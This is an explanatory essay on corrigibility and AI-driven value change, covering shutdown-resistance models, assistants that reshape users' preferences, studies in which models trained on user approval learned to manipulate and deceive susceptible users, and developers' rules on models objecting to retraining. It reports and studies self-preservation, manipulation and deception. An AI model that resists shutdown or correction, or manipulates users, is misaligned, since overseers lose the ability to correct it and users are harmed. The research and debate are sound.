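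| Option | If shut down early | If shut down later | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 1 paperclip (90% likely) | 3 paperclips (10% likely) | 1.2 |
| Resist | 0 paperclips (10% likely) | 2 paperclips (90% likely) | 1.8 |

An ordinary maximiser resists, because 1.8 is more than 1.2. A POST agent compares the options separately for each length of life. Allowing the shutdown gives it one more paperclip in both cases, so it does. Thornley calls this *Neutrality*: the agent never accepts a loss to make one length of life more likely than another. The rule resembles the unanimity criterion, with possible lengths of life in place of selves. Unlike Armstrong's method, it doesn't depend on calculating an exact compensation, because even a million extra paperclips in the long life would not make the agent prefer it to a short one.

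To derive Neutrality, Thornley assumes that an agent won't give anything up to change the odds between outcomes if it has no preference between them. For example, someone with no favourite among five ice cream flavours wouldn't bribe the seller to rig a wheel that picks one. Resisting shutdown must also require the agent to give something up. Thornley thinks it almost always does, since time and energy used to resist can't go towards making paperclips.

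An agent whose preferences have gaps can be exploited. Someone with no preference between pistachio and either kind of mint might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then swap the pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than she started with. Thornley's answer is McClennen's resolute choice, in which an agent keeps to its plans. His answer requires resolute choice only to be possible, not rational, because a designer can train an agent to choose this way.

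Neutrality also doesn't settle every case. An agent might build its paperclip factory on top of the shutdown button because that was the most convenient site. Thornley suggests having several ways to shut the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. Surviving after resisting shutdown might also be evidence that the agent is powerful. If that evidence led it to expect 10 paperclips from a long life instead of 2, allowing shutdown would no longer be the better choice for every length of life. Thornley replies that surviving after very little resistance would be even stronger evidence of power, so the agent would put little effort into resisting and would probably fail.

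A POST agent must also do useful work. Suppose it manages someone's money and can add $1 to her account now or $3 later, with a 1% chance that it will shut down before the later payment. The $1 is better if the agent's life is short, and the $3 is better if its life is long. To choose, Thornley has the agent add up its utilities for all the possible lengths while ignoring how likely each one is. The $1 counts in both the short life and the long one, for a total of 2, while the $3 counts only in the long one, for a total of 3, so the agent waits. But if the later payment were $1.50, the agent would take the $1, although waiting is worth almost $1.49 on average. Designers could reduce such losses by training it to count gains in a longer life more heavily. They can choose the common scale, which nobody could do for Aneri, but they must do so before they know which cases the agent will face.

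Thorstad thinks the approach sacrifices too much performance. He discusses experiments in which Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained simple agents to collect coins on a grid. The agents got less reward if they kept choosing lives of the same length. They learned to collect coins almost as well as possible for whatever length of life they had, but they chose between a short life and a long one at random, even when the long one offered many more coins. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* extends the training to language models. Choosing at random does lose coins, as Thorstad says, but it is also what makes the agents safe, and people who want more coins can keep an agent running themselves.

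### Putting obedience first

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, replaces the single goal with several ranked ones. He first proves that if an agent maximises its discounted total reward, no single reward function can meet all five requirements for a shutdown button in every environment where the agent can shut down or tamper with its rewards, and where some disasters earn it positive reward.

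Nayebi's agent instead has five utility functions. In order of priority, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task. Each has a weight large enough that the agent won't sacrifice it for the ones below. Suppose the task score ranges from −10 to 10 and the weights are 44, 30, 22, 21 and 1. Waiting scores +1 and acting without approval scores −1, so failing to wait lowers the agent's total utility by 88. The most it could gain from telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and doing the task is 44 + 21 + 20 = 85, so it waits.

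This works because Nayebi limits how much the task can be worth. Alessio Benavoli and colleagues show in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) that without a limit, no finite penalty is enough. *The Law of Stop* explains that a rule never to disobey a shutdown command would require a penalty infinitely larger than any reward for the task, so designers have to rank obedience above everything else.

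An agent of this kind doesn't need to be uncertain about its goal or to trust the human's judgement. It would wait for her even if she were wrong 60% of the time, although in the off-switch example waiting would then be worth −1.6 and switching off would be worth 0. Nayebi proves that corrigibility and benefit are logically independent, so a corrigible agent can do harm on balance, and a beneficial one can resist correction. To guarantee a benefit, he has to assume that the human always switches the agent off when its action looks worse than doing nothing.

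Nayebi also proves a result for agents that act over many rounds, build other agents, and have learned their utilities imperfectly. It limits the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible. For *T* rounds and a discount factor γ, the limit is proportional to the agent's errors multiplied by

1 + 1/γ + 1/γ² + … + 1/γ<sup>*T*−1</sup>.

Like the limit that Tětek and colleagues found for careless optimisers, the sum grows quickly because discounting makes later failures count for little at the start. The theorem also requires each safety margin to be larger than 2*M*γ/(1 − γ), where *M* is the total of the weights, with the task's weight multiplied by its maximum value. One of the margins is always smaller than the fourth weight, and *M* is more than four times that weight, so the requirement can be met only if γ is below 1/9. With γ = 0.1, the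 sum for ten rounds is more than a billion. The guarantee is therefore of little use for a patient agent on a long job, which is also the kind of agent that Thornley's Third Theorem gives reason to worry about.

Nayebi's agents pass their five utilities on to any agents they build, but an attacker might overwrite those utilities. No general test can determine whether an altered agent will ever misbehave. Given any computer program, one could build an agent that misbehaves if and only if that program stops running. A test that worked for every agent would therefore reveal whether any given program stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can do this for every program. Nayebi shows that inspectors can efficiently check an agent's behaviour over a fixed number of steps, but an agent that passes might still misbehave on the next step.

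## An AI assistant that changes what its user wants

An agent can obey every instruction and leave its off switch alone, yet still influence the person who instructs it. Carroll and colleagues begin with Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat well, even if that means refusing her later requests for unhealthy food. She later tells it to forget all that and order fast food. So far the assistant is in the same position as Ulysses's crew. But suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than reminding her to eat vegetables. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt and is truly satisfied. Unlike Ulysses's crew, who had no part in changing his mind, the assistant caused the change it now acts on.

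### Ratings that depend on the user

Engineers usually model such an assistant as choosing actions that change the state of the world, while one fixed *reward function* rates every step. Carroll and colleagues add the person's *cognitive state*, θ, which covers anything that affects her ratings, including her beliefs and moods as well as her values. An action *a* now affects both the world and the person, according to the probabilities

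T(*s*′, θ′ given *s*, θ, *a*),

where *s* and *s*′ are the states of the world before and after the action, and θ and θ′ are her cognitive states. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R<sub>θ</sub>, which can rate any step, even one she takes in a different state. The Alice who worries about her health can therefore rate the burger that a carefree Alice will eat next year.

A policy is best according to θ if it has the highest expected total R<sub>θ</sub> over the whole course of events. The choice between Stay and Change was normatively ambiguous because no policy was best according to both values A and B.

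Carroll and colleagues' main example of such ambiguity is Bob, whose AI system can do nothing or show him conspiracy theories. If it shows him them, he becomes a believer by the next step. If it does nothing, he returns to his original state or stays in it.

| Bob's state | Rating of doing nothing | Rating of conspiracy content |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
| Influenced | −100 | 100 |

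Under real-time evaluation, showing Bob conspiracy videos at both of two steps scores −100 + 100 = 0, while doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps the totals are 100 and 30, and each further step adds 100 to the first and only 10 to the second. Bob's original objection is therefore a one-time loss of 100, which the system can make up given enough steps. Final evaluation favors the conspiracy video after a single step, because the new Bob rates it at 100, whereas the old Bob would have rated doing nothing at 10.

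The original Bob can't settle the argument by objecting more strongly, even though he stood to lose every later step as well. If he may raise his numbers to win, so may the influenced Bob, and neither has a reason to stop. The result also depends on both Bobs using the same rating scale. If we divide the influenced Bob's ratings by 20, real-time evaluation never favours the conspiracies, however long the system runs.

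Under real-time evaluation, a system can even score best by making a change that the person opposes in every state. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, a person in her original state rates the system doing nothing at 5 and influencing her at 0. Once influenced, she rates them at 25 and 20. In both states, she prefers to be left alone by 5 points. Yet over three steps, the system does best by influencing her twice and then stopping, which scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, compared with 15 for leaving her alone. Its incentive to influence her comes entirely from where we put the zero on her later scale. If we subtract 20 from her later ratings, they match her earlier ones and the system gains nothing by influencing her.

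### How far ahead the system looks

Since Bob is safe over two steps, a designer might stop the system from looking further ahead. This removes some incentives, because some kinds of influence take many steps to carry out or to pay off. Carroll and colleagues prove that real-time evaluation will favour a change once the horizon is long enough, if the person's long-run average rating would be higher after the change than it could be without it. The proof covers cases with two cognitive states, no randomness, and a change that only the system can cause and nobody can undo.

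But a system with a short horizon can also fail to account for the harm its influence does later. A misleading headline gets a click but makes the reader trust the site less afterward. A system that optimizes only for the next click will choose that headline, while one with a longer horizon will usually choose real news. Carroll and colleagues report that YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

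It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system plans. In 2016 YouTube's recommender chose videos one at a time, based on how long it predicted the user would keep watching in that session. Carroll and colleagues show that such a system will end up with the same policy as one that plans the whole session if engineers keep retraining it on the results of its own choices and its predictions are accurate enough.

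### The poet who gets his wish

Initial evaluation protects Bob as long as he starts in his original state. If he is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, it will keep showing him conspiracies, and if he loses interest, it will draw him back. A therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the first session might keep encouraging the unhealthy habits of thought he approved of then. Retraining may not fix this lock-in, because a person who is still in the same state will express the same preferences again.

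Even initial evaluation may not keep a person as he is, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example they adapt from Parfit and name after him. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy, but he has never got round to it. His assistant could motivate him, but if he becomes a poet, he will come to dislike the life and rate every step of it at −10.

Derek's initial preferences imply that the assistant should urge him to become a poet and keep urging him to remain one. After a hundred steps at −10 each, his real-time total is −1,000, and we could make it as bad as we liked by increasing the penalty per step. The assistant does not aim to change his values, but he loses his ambition to be a poet as a side effect of becoming one.

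Carroll and colleagues consider it undesirable to make someone permanently unhappy for a goal they no longer have. That seems right when the assistant keeps pushing Derek after he has begged it to stop. It is less clear that the assistant was wrong to encourage him at first, because he knew poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway. Parfit himself also wanted to be a poet even if he later stopped wanting to.

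### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives a designer might give such a system. In the table, R<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) is the rating that a person in state θ gives to step *t*. Her state is θ₀ at the start, θ<sub>*t*</sub> at step *t* and θ<sub>*H*</sub> at the end. Under each objective, the system maximises the expected value of the corresponding formula.

| Objective | Formula or rule | Motive | Failure |
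|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> R<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*t*) | Whoever lives through a moment should judge it | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> R<sub>θ<sub>*H*</sub></sub>(*t*) | People judge better in retrospect | Permits any influence the person ends up approving |
| Initial | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> R<sub>θ₀</sub>(*t*) | The system can't gain by changing the ratings | Lock-in, and Derek's unhappiness |
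| Natural shifts | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> Σ<sub>θ</sub> P(θ<sub>*t*</sub> = θ given no action) × R<sub>θ</sub>(*t*) | People should develop as they would have without the system | Ignores better ways to develop, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> R<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*t*), using only policies under which θ develops as it would with no action | Rules out influence, then serves the present self | Excludes helpful influence and may leave little to do |
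| Myopic | R<sub>θ<sub>*t*</sub></sub>(*t*), one step at a time | A system that ignores the future won't try to shape it | Still chooses clickbait, and is less capable |
| Privileged | Σ<sub>*t*</sub> R<sub>θ*</sub>(*t*) for a chosen θ* | One standard is correct | Someone must identify θ*, and serving it can push the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | No reachable θ rates the policy below no action, and no other such policy is better for one θ and at least as good for all | Nobody the person could become has a complaint | Often permits only inaction |

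If Bob begins in his original state, the assistant shows him conspiracies under final evaluation, and also under real-time evaluation over three or more steps. It leaves him alone under five of the other objectives, and under the privileged objective if θ* is his original state. The assistant pushes Derek into poetry under initial, natural-shifts and myopic evaluation, and under final evaluation until the last step, but leaves him alone under real-time evaluation. The constrained objective and ParetoUD are the only ones under which it leaves both men alone whatever standard the designer prefers, and it does so by doing nothing.

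This might seem like the right answer for Bob, but Carroll and colleagues also describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she doesn't want. Once she has exercised, she has more energy and is glad of the nudges, even those she got while she was tired. Diana's numbers are exactly the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must either have the AI turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist or have it leave Diana on the couch.

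Carroll and colleagues partly agree with the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the two cases different, but they doubt that designers could ever collect all the relevant information as ratings. A system that talks to people about everything will meet many people like Bob and many people like Diana, and a designer has to choose its objective before knowing which is which.

### When every possible self has a veto

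ParetoUD, short for Pareto efficiency and "unambiguous desirability", is Carroll and colleagues' version of unanimity. It gives a person a veto in every state of mind they could reach. Over three steps, the original Bob rates inaction at 30 and constant conspiracy videos at −300, so he vetoes the videos. Even a single video would lower his total by 110. The influenced Bob would rate inaction at −300, but his objection doesn't count, because the test rules out only policies that are worse than inaction.

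ParetoUD sometimes allows a change. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The undecided Taylor, the Taylor who becomes a cook and the Taylor who becomes a teacher all agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The assistant may then encourage Taylor towards either career. ParetoUD doesn't determine which, though the cook and the teacher would disagree about which it should be.

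Taylor's case is unusual because a single objector is enough to block a policy. A more persuasive assistant makes the problem worse because it can bring about more states of mind, each of which adds a possible objector. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a later response to the model, concludes that this kind of caution makes alignment trivial unless someone adds a standard for judging how preferences change. Carroll and colleagues suggest that if no action is good by everyone's ratings, perhaps the developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

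It is also unclear what counts as doing nothing when a system has to show the user something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat real news as the default because a site that ranks by votes would probably show it, and they admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary. A different default would change which policies each self could veto.

### Why not add her values to the state?

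An engineer might think the difficulty comes from separating the person's values from the rest of the world. If her cognitive state is treated as part of the state of the world, a single reward function can take it as an input, and the standard for judging outcomes never changes. Becker and Murphy treated the smoker's stock of past smoking in much the same way.

But someone still has to write that function. Bob would rate the step in which he watches his first conspiracy video at −100 before watching and at 100 afterwards, so the function needs a rule for choosing between the two ratings. The obvious rule is to use the preferences he has when the step begins. This is real-time evaluation, under which the assistant goes on to recommend more videos.

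Carroll and colleagues prove that an ordinary model with one fixed reward function can represent any rule, good or bad, for scoring a whole course of events, if its state includes the full history. Adding values to the state is therefore a convenient way for engineers to write down which evaluator they have chosen, but they must still choose it themselves.

### Legitimate and illegitimate change

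Perhaps Bob and Diana differ in how the system changes them. The researcher Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that people's values are malleable and can be changed in legitimate or illegitimate ways. On this view, AI systems should not change values illegitimately, but they should also not prevent legitimate changes, as lock-in would.

Ammann illustrates the difference with two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends weeks listening carefully to jazz until he enjoys it. Elsa joins a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make all its members love jazz. Both end up with the same new value, so we can object to what happened to Elsa without objecting to jazz. According to Ammann, the difference is that Daniel directed the change himself and could have slowed or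 stopped it at any time, while the cult took that control away from Elsa.

Daniel resembles Callard's music student, and Elsa resembles the convert to a sect. Under Callard's theory, the student and the convert would be hard to tell apart without an outside standard. Ammann also needs a standard, but it applies to the process, much as a voter can accept an election as legitimate while disliking the winner. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them.

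Many real cases are harder to judge. Ammann's third character, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a recommendation algorithm keeps suggesting videos about it. Nobody coerced Finley, but Finley never set out to love jazz, and the company designed the algorithm mainly to make money. Ammann thinks the change is neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate.

A test of process will also reject some changes that turn out well. Ammann accepts that it would forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful, because nobody could back out. Being able to back out can't always be necessary for a change to be legitimate, since parents can't undo having a child and most people don't think the parents' new values are illegitimate. It isn't always enough, either. Alice could go back to eating vegetables tomorrow, but her assistant has removed her wish to. The stronger objection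 to what the assistant did is that she never asked it to calm her worries and probably didn't notice it doing so.

Carroll and colleagues' reward functions can't express this objection directly, because they rate actions, not changes from one cognitive state to another. The researchers suggest letting people rate those changes too. Alice could then say she would accept a change of mind caused by new medical evidence but not one caused by soothing. But the carefree Alice might rate the soothing highly as well, so the designer would again have to decide which Alice to ask.

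### How far can AI move people?

Bob changes completely after one video. Researchers studying how easily real people change have mostly looked at political opinions and other beliefs. Carroll and colleagues include these in a person's cognitive state in their model, but someone can change her mind about a tax without changing what she cares about.

In four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*) found that AI systems were more persuasive in open argument than professional canvassers, world championship debaters and the winners of an online persuasion tournament. This held even when the experts chose their own topics, prepared in advance and could win £1,000. The advantage seems to come from supplying more information faster. After coaching, the experts could match an AI system limited to human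 speed and length. In the last experiment, AI raised nearly three times as much money for Save the Children as professional fundraisers did.

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven leading models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least.

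In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking to GPT-4o changed British people's opinions 41% more than reading a message it had written. With GPT-4.5, the difference was 52%. A month after people talked to GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the change in opinion remained.

People may also defend their opinions less when they talk to a machine. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, though a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many believed an AI system's opinion was fixed, so they saw little point in arguing with it.

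In all these experiments, the system was trying to persuade. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) compared models instructed to argue for one side with models that simply discussed the topic. The instructions made models much more persuasive, and models without them had no detectable effect.

Alice's assistant falls somewhere between the two, because it pursues an aim without announcing it. The closest test is an eight-week field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third also used an ordinary chatbot, then had one openly persuasive conversation.

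| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Equivalent on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a persuasive conversation. Even if the open conversation's effect faded as much as GPT-4o's effect did in a month, 8 or 9 of the 21 points would remain.

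*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) also finds no evidence that AI's persuasiveness in experiments has carried over into real politics. But the hidden chatbot in the experiment had to wait for a particular policy to come up, whereas an assistant like Alice's works on something she discusses with it every day and can use any method that happens to satisfy her. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot can't easily convert people covertly on a chosen political topic, but weaker evidence about slow changes in what a person wants from her own life.

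### Systems trained on approval

Developers don't usually choose explicitly among the eight objectives, but Carroll and colleagues argue that the training methods developers use come close to some of them. A recommender that learns from clicks uses something like real-time evaluation, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. A chatbot that learned from a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after every reply would do the same. If users rated only the whole conversation, training would be closer to final evaluation, because they would judge it as they were when it ended.

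Chatbots are usually trained by having people compare finished answers, which also resembles final evaluation. Carroll and colleagues point out that this training may reward an answer for flattering the reader, sounding authoritative or hiding information. The resemblance is loose, because the people who compare answers are often not the ones who will use the system, and training combines the judgements of many people.

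*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports a real experiment in which 3,996 Americans each discussed with an AI model a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model argued for the theory with some of them and against it with others, and it could raise belief substantially as well as lower it. The people it argued towards the conspiracy rated it as more informative and more collaborative than the others did, and reported more trust in AI. This suggests that a developer who trained a system on such ratings would be rewarding it for changing people into someone like Bob.

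In the same experiments, later corrections reversed the effect, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. These safeguards work because conspiracy theories are usually false. They wouldn't stop an assistant from encouraging Derek to write poetry or Alice to worry less, since it could do either without saying anything untrue.

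Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues trained language models directly on approval from simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025). The models learned to manipulate and deceive these users to get better ratings. When only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the models learned to recognise them and behaved well with everybody else. A developer who checked average behaviour could easily miss the manipulation.

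A milder case occurred outside the laboratory in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. OpenAI thought a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Many users had liked the new version in early tests, so their reactions gave the company little warning.

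## What developers' written rules say about changing a model's values

When OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o, it changed the model's behaviour without consulting it. But a model that has learned values in training might prefer to keep them, as the realistic agent did. Developers therefore need to decide whose judgement to follow when a model objects to being changed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft have each published an answer.

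Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) attributes most foreseeable failures of AI models to harmful values, too little knowledge or too little wisdom, so the company tries to give Claude good values and judgement of its own. OpenAI announced a new version of its equivalent, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, but Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the company admits they don't yet fully do so.

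Microsoft AI published its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* as a draft for public consultation in September 2026. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that Microsoft intends the 37-page text to guide the models it develops from 2027. Microsoft has not yet used the draft in training, so it is evidence of what the company wants, not of how any existing model behaves.

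### Objecting without resisting

Anthropic ranks being "broadly safe" above being ethical. *Being Broadly Safe*, a chapter of its constitution, explains that this means Claude must not actively undermine people with the proper authority to act as a check on AI systems. Telling Claude to stop is one such check. Being broadly safe doesn't mean blind obedience, even to Anthropic.

Under the constitution, Claude may voice disagreement and openly refuse a task it considers sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector would. It must not lie to its overseers, secretly do worse work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown. It also must not influence its own values, or another model's, in ways its overseers would forbid.

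Suppose Anthropic decided to retrain Claude to help with something that Claude considers cruel. Claude would be allowed to object and to refuse to write the training examples, but not to write bad examples on purpose or pretend that the training had worked. If the retraining succeeded, the new Claude would no longer object. The right to refuse would have let the old Claude avoid taking part in the cruelty, but it wouldn't have protected the values that led it to refuse.

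OpenAI goes further by asking models to help actively with oversight. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026), a Japanese news report that compares the October text with the August one, describes a new "Root"-level principle on human oversight, which no instruction in a conversation can override. It requires a model to cooperate when authorised people monitor, correct, replace or stop it, and forbids it to hide relevant information or obstruct them, even indirectly. The same duties cover people's control over future models, so a model that helps to train its successor must not hide relevant information or obstruct people to protect its own values. The August version already told models not to make avoiding shutdown a goal, but it had no separate principle on oversight.

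A model that disagrees with an authorised decision should raise its concern through proper channels. It can still refuse to help with some things, such as developing weapons of mass destruction. But the principle does not allow it to refuse correction, and leaves unclear what it should do with an objection when no channel exists.

Microsoft's draft rules would bar its models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning, according to *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026). *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) adds that the draft ranks human control above a model's capability and autonomy, and that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. A model could openly object to being shut down without breaking either ban as long as it then complied, but concealing the objection might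 break the ban on hidden reasoning.

The companies all leave decisions about changing a model's values to authorised people, who could use any evaluator they liked. None lets the model decide by its present values (initial evaluation) or relies on the approval of the model that results (final evaluation). Their approach is closer to Ammann's test of legitimate change, which depends on how a change comes about and not on whether the new values rank higher.

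Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should stop helping and become passive if it has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights (the numbers set during training) or that Anthropic itself is engaged in extreme misconduct. Even then, Claude should not deceive anyone, sabotage anything or resist retraining. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to justify such behaviour by its opinion of its overseers, because that opinion could also be mistaken.

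### Why a model with good values might defer

Anthropic mainly argues that nobody can yet check a model's values well enough to rely on them. Training is imprecise, so a model may have acquired bad values it hasn't detected, and people need to be able to find and correct them. Anthropic says a good person in Claude's position would accept oversight for this reason.

Suppose a company is about to retrain a model, and retraining does 100 units of good if the model's values are bad and 10 units of harm if they are good. The model is confident that its values are good, but it would be just as confident if they were bad. Models that resist whenever they feel confident will therefore preserve bad values as well as good ones. Always accepting retraining is better on average if the chance that the values are bad is more than 1 in 11, or about 9%. At a 20% chance, accepting does 20 − 8 = 12 units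 of good on average.

A model with excellent values will sometimes lose them under this rule. Anthropic concedes this, writing that Claude must not act against oversight even where doing so would be good. It says it hopes the downside is small and accepts it because people are still so poor at verifying what motivates a model.

Anthropic also wants Claude's commitment to hold whether or not Claude doubts its own judgement. The rule is therefore meant to hold even after the kind of programming error that made the robot in the off-switch game too confident to defer. OpenAI does use doubt as a reason, since the Spec warns that a model's judgement may be wrong even when the model feels certain. But the principle is at Root level, so a model that no longer has any doubts must still follow it. Both protections depend on training having instilled the rule, and nobody can fully verify that either.

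The companies differ on how long deference should last. Anthropic ties its argument to the current period of AI development and says it aims to give Claude more autonomy as trust grows. OpenAI also has a reason for deference that doesn't depend on trust. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's goal, not something its models should pursue on their own initiative. In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and OpenAI argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. If researchers found a reliable way to verify a model's values, much of Anthropic's argument would no longer apply. OpenAI could still say that people ought to govern themselves, even if a machine would govern them better.

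### Mistaken overseers

The example's figure of 10 units of harm may be too low. Mistaken retraining does limited damage if people soon notice and retrain the model again, which they can do because the retrained model also accepts correction. But overseers with bad aims wouldn't want to reverse the change. If retraining a good model did 100 units of harm instead of 10, accepting it would be better only if the model's values were more likely to be bad than good. With a 20% chance that they are bad, accepting would be worth 20 − 80 = −60 units.

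So the case for deference rests both on nobody being able to verify a model's values and on overseers being fairly reliable, or on other people being able to undo their mistakes. Anthropic tries to limit the danger by telling Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. This would make a takeover with Claude's help harder, but a company set on one could retrain the model first. Laws, outside inspectors and employees who object would have to prevent that, because the model is not allowed to.

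Deference may also weaken the values it is supposed to protect. Anthropic considered building an AI system that cares only about obeying an outside authority, such as a company or a document. Such a system would refuse to make a biological weapon because the rules forbid it, not because it cares about the victims. If it rejected the authority, it would have no other reason to behave well. Anthropic also worries that training a model to be obedient and indifferent could have unintended effects on its character. It therefore gives Claude ethical values as well as a priority on safety, hoping that each will serve as insurance if the other fails.

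Others consider this combination more dangerous than simple obedience. A model that cares about the world's long-term future may conclude that it has to evade its overseers for the greater good, while one that only wants to carry out today's instructions has no such motive. Some also worry that permitting a model to refuse unethical orders will make it less obedient in general. Mowshowitz (2026) takes the opposite view in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He describes the Spec as a set of rules for action, whereas the constitution emphasizes character, and he regrets that OpenAI removed much of its earlier language about loving humanity and being curious.

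This dispute is partly about how models generalise from training, so experiments could help settle it. Each company currently relies on a different answer. An obedient model without values of its own would be safer than one with them if it stayed obedient, but worse if it didn't.

### Can a model's approval count?

Anthropic hopes that Claude will examine the constitution and come to endorse it. It has asked Claude models for comments on the text and says it wants to know if Claude disagrees, because that could change Anthropic's decisions. But it doesn't treat Claude's endorsement as strong evidence that the constitution is right, since it trained Claude on the constitution.

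This is the right response to the problem of the complacency pill. If a company trains a model to accept a set of values and then asks whether it approves of them, it will probably say yes whatever the values are. Disagreement is more informative because it has survived training that pushed the other way. The model may still be wrong, since the training may have failed, but its disagreement gives the company a reason to re-examine the values. Claude's reflective judgement can therefore influence a change in its values, though it can't veto one.

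OpenAI discusses reflection most fully when it writes about users. In one example from the Spec, which 日本時事新聞 describes, a user has asked the model not to let them order sweets on impulse and later asks for a chocolate lava cake. The model should ask whether the user wants to make an exception or wait before deciding, rather than place the order at once or flatly refuse. Alice's assistant faced nearly the same choice. OpenAI's answer lets the user's later self decide after a reminder, without giving either the earlier or the later self automatic priority.

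According to the Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, a model may point out that a user is likely to regret sending an angry email, but it may not treat its forecast of the user's eventual decision as one the user has already made. OpenAI applies the same approach to instructions from developers and from itself. If a model predicts that OpenAI's staff would cancel a planned retraining after thinking about it for another year, it may tell them so, but it may not act as if they had already cancelled it. Yudkowsky and colleagues suggested that an AI system might do what people would tell it to do if they knew more and could think for longer. Under the Spec, a model can help people reflect in this way, but it can't act on the decision it predicts they would reach unless they make that decision themselves.

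The companies' standards also change. The October text is the eighth version of the Spec since May 2024, and Anthropic expects to keep revising its constitution. Mowshowitz compared the October version with its predecessor, found the two similar in philosophy and practice, and judged most of the small edits to be improvements. Gandhi's friend could judge each pill in a similar way. OpenAI publishes a history of its changes, so anyone can also compare the latest version with the first and see how much has changed overall. When a company asks its models for comments, as Anthropic does, models trained on one version may help shape the next.

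### The preferences of retired models

A model might have interests that count against changing it, even if the change makes it safer. Anthropic treats this as an open question. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic's constitution discusses consciousness and moral rights because sophisticated AI systems raise new questions about them, and that the company expects its thinking to develop. Even if Claude has interests, it is unclear whether new values would harm it. They might if judged by its present values, but on Bricker's account Claude could be better off if it found the new life more satisfying. A company could also remove any complaint by training the model not to mind being changed.

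Anthropic has made some commitments to models it retires, though retirement ends a model's use without changing its values. It will preserve the weights of every model it has released publicly or used significantly inside the company, for at least as long as the company exists. Before retiring a model, it will interview the model about its development and use and record any preferences the model has about future models. In *Model deprecations*, Anthropic acknowledges that retirement carries risks to safety and to the welfare of models.

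Anthropic first tried the interview with Claude Sonnet 3.6. According to Anthropic, the model was generally neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard procedure and published a pilot page of advice for those users. The requests were easy to grant and would not have prevented the retirement.

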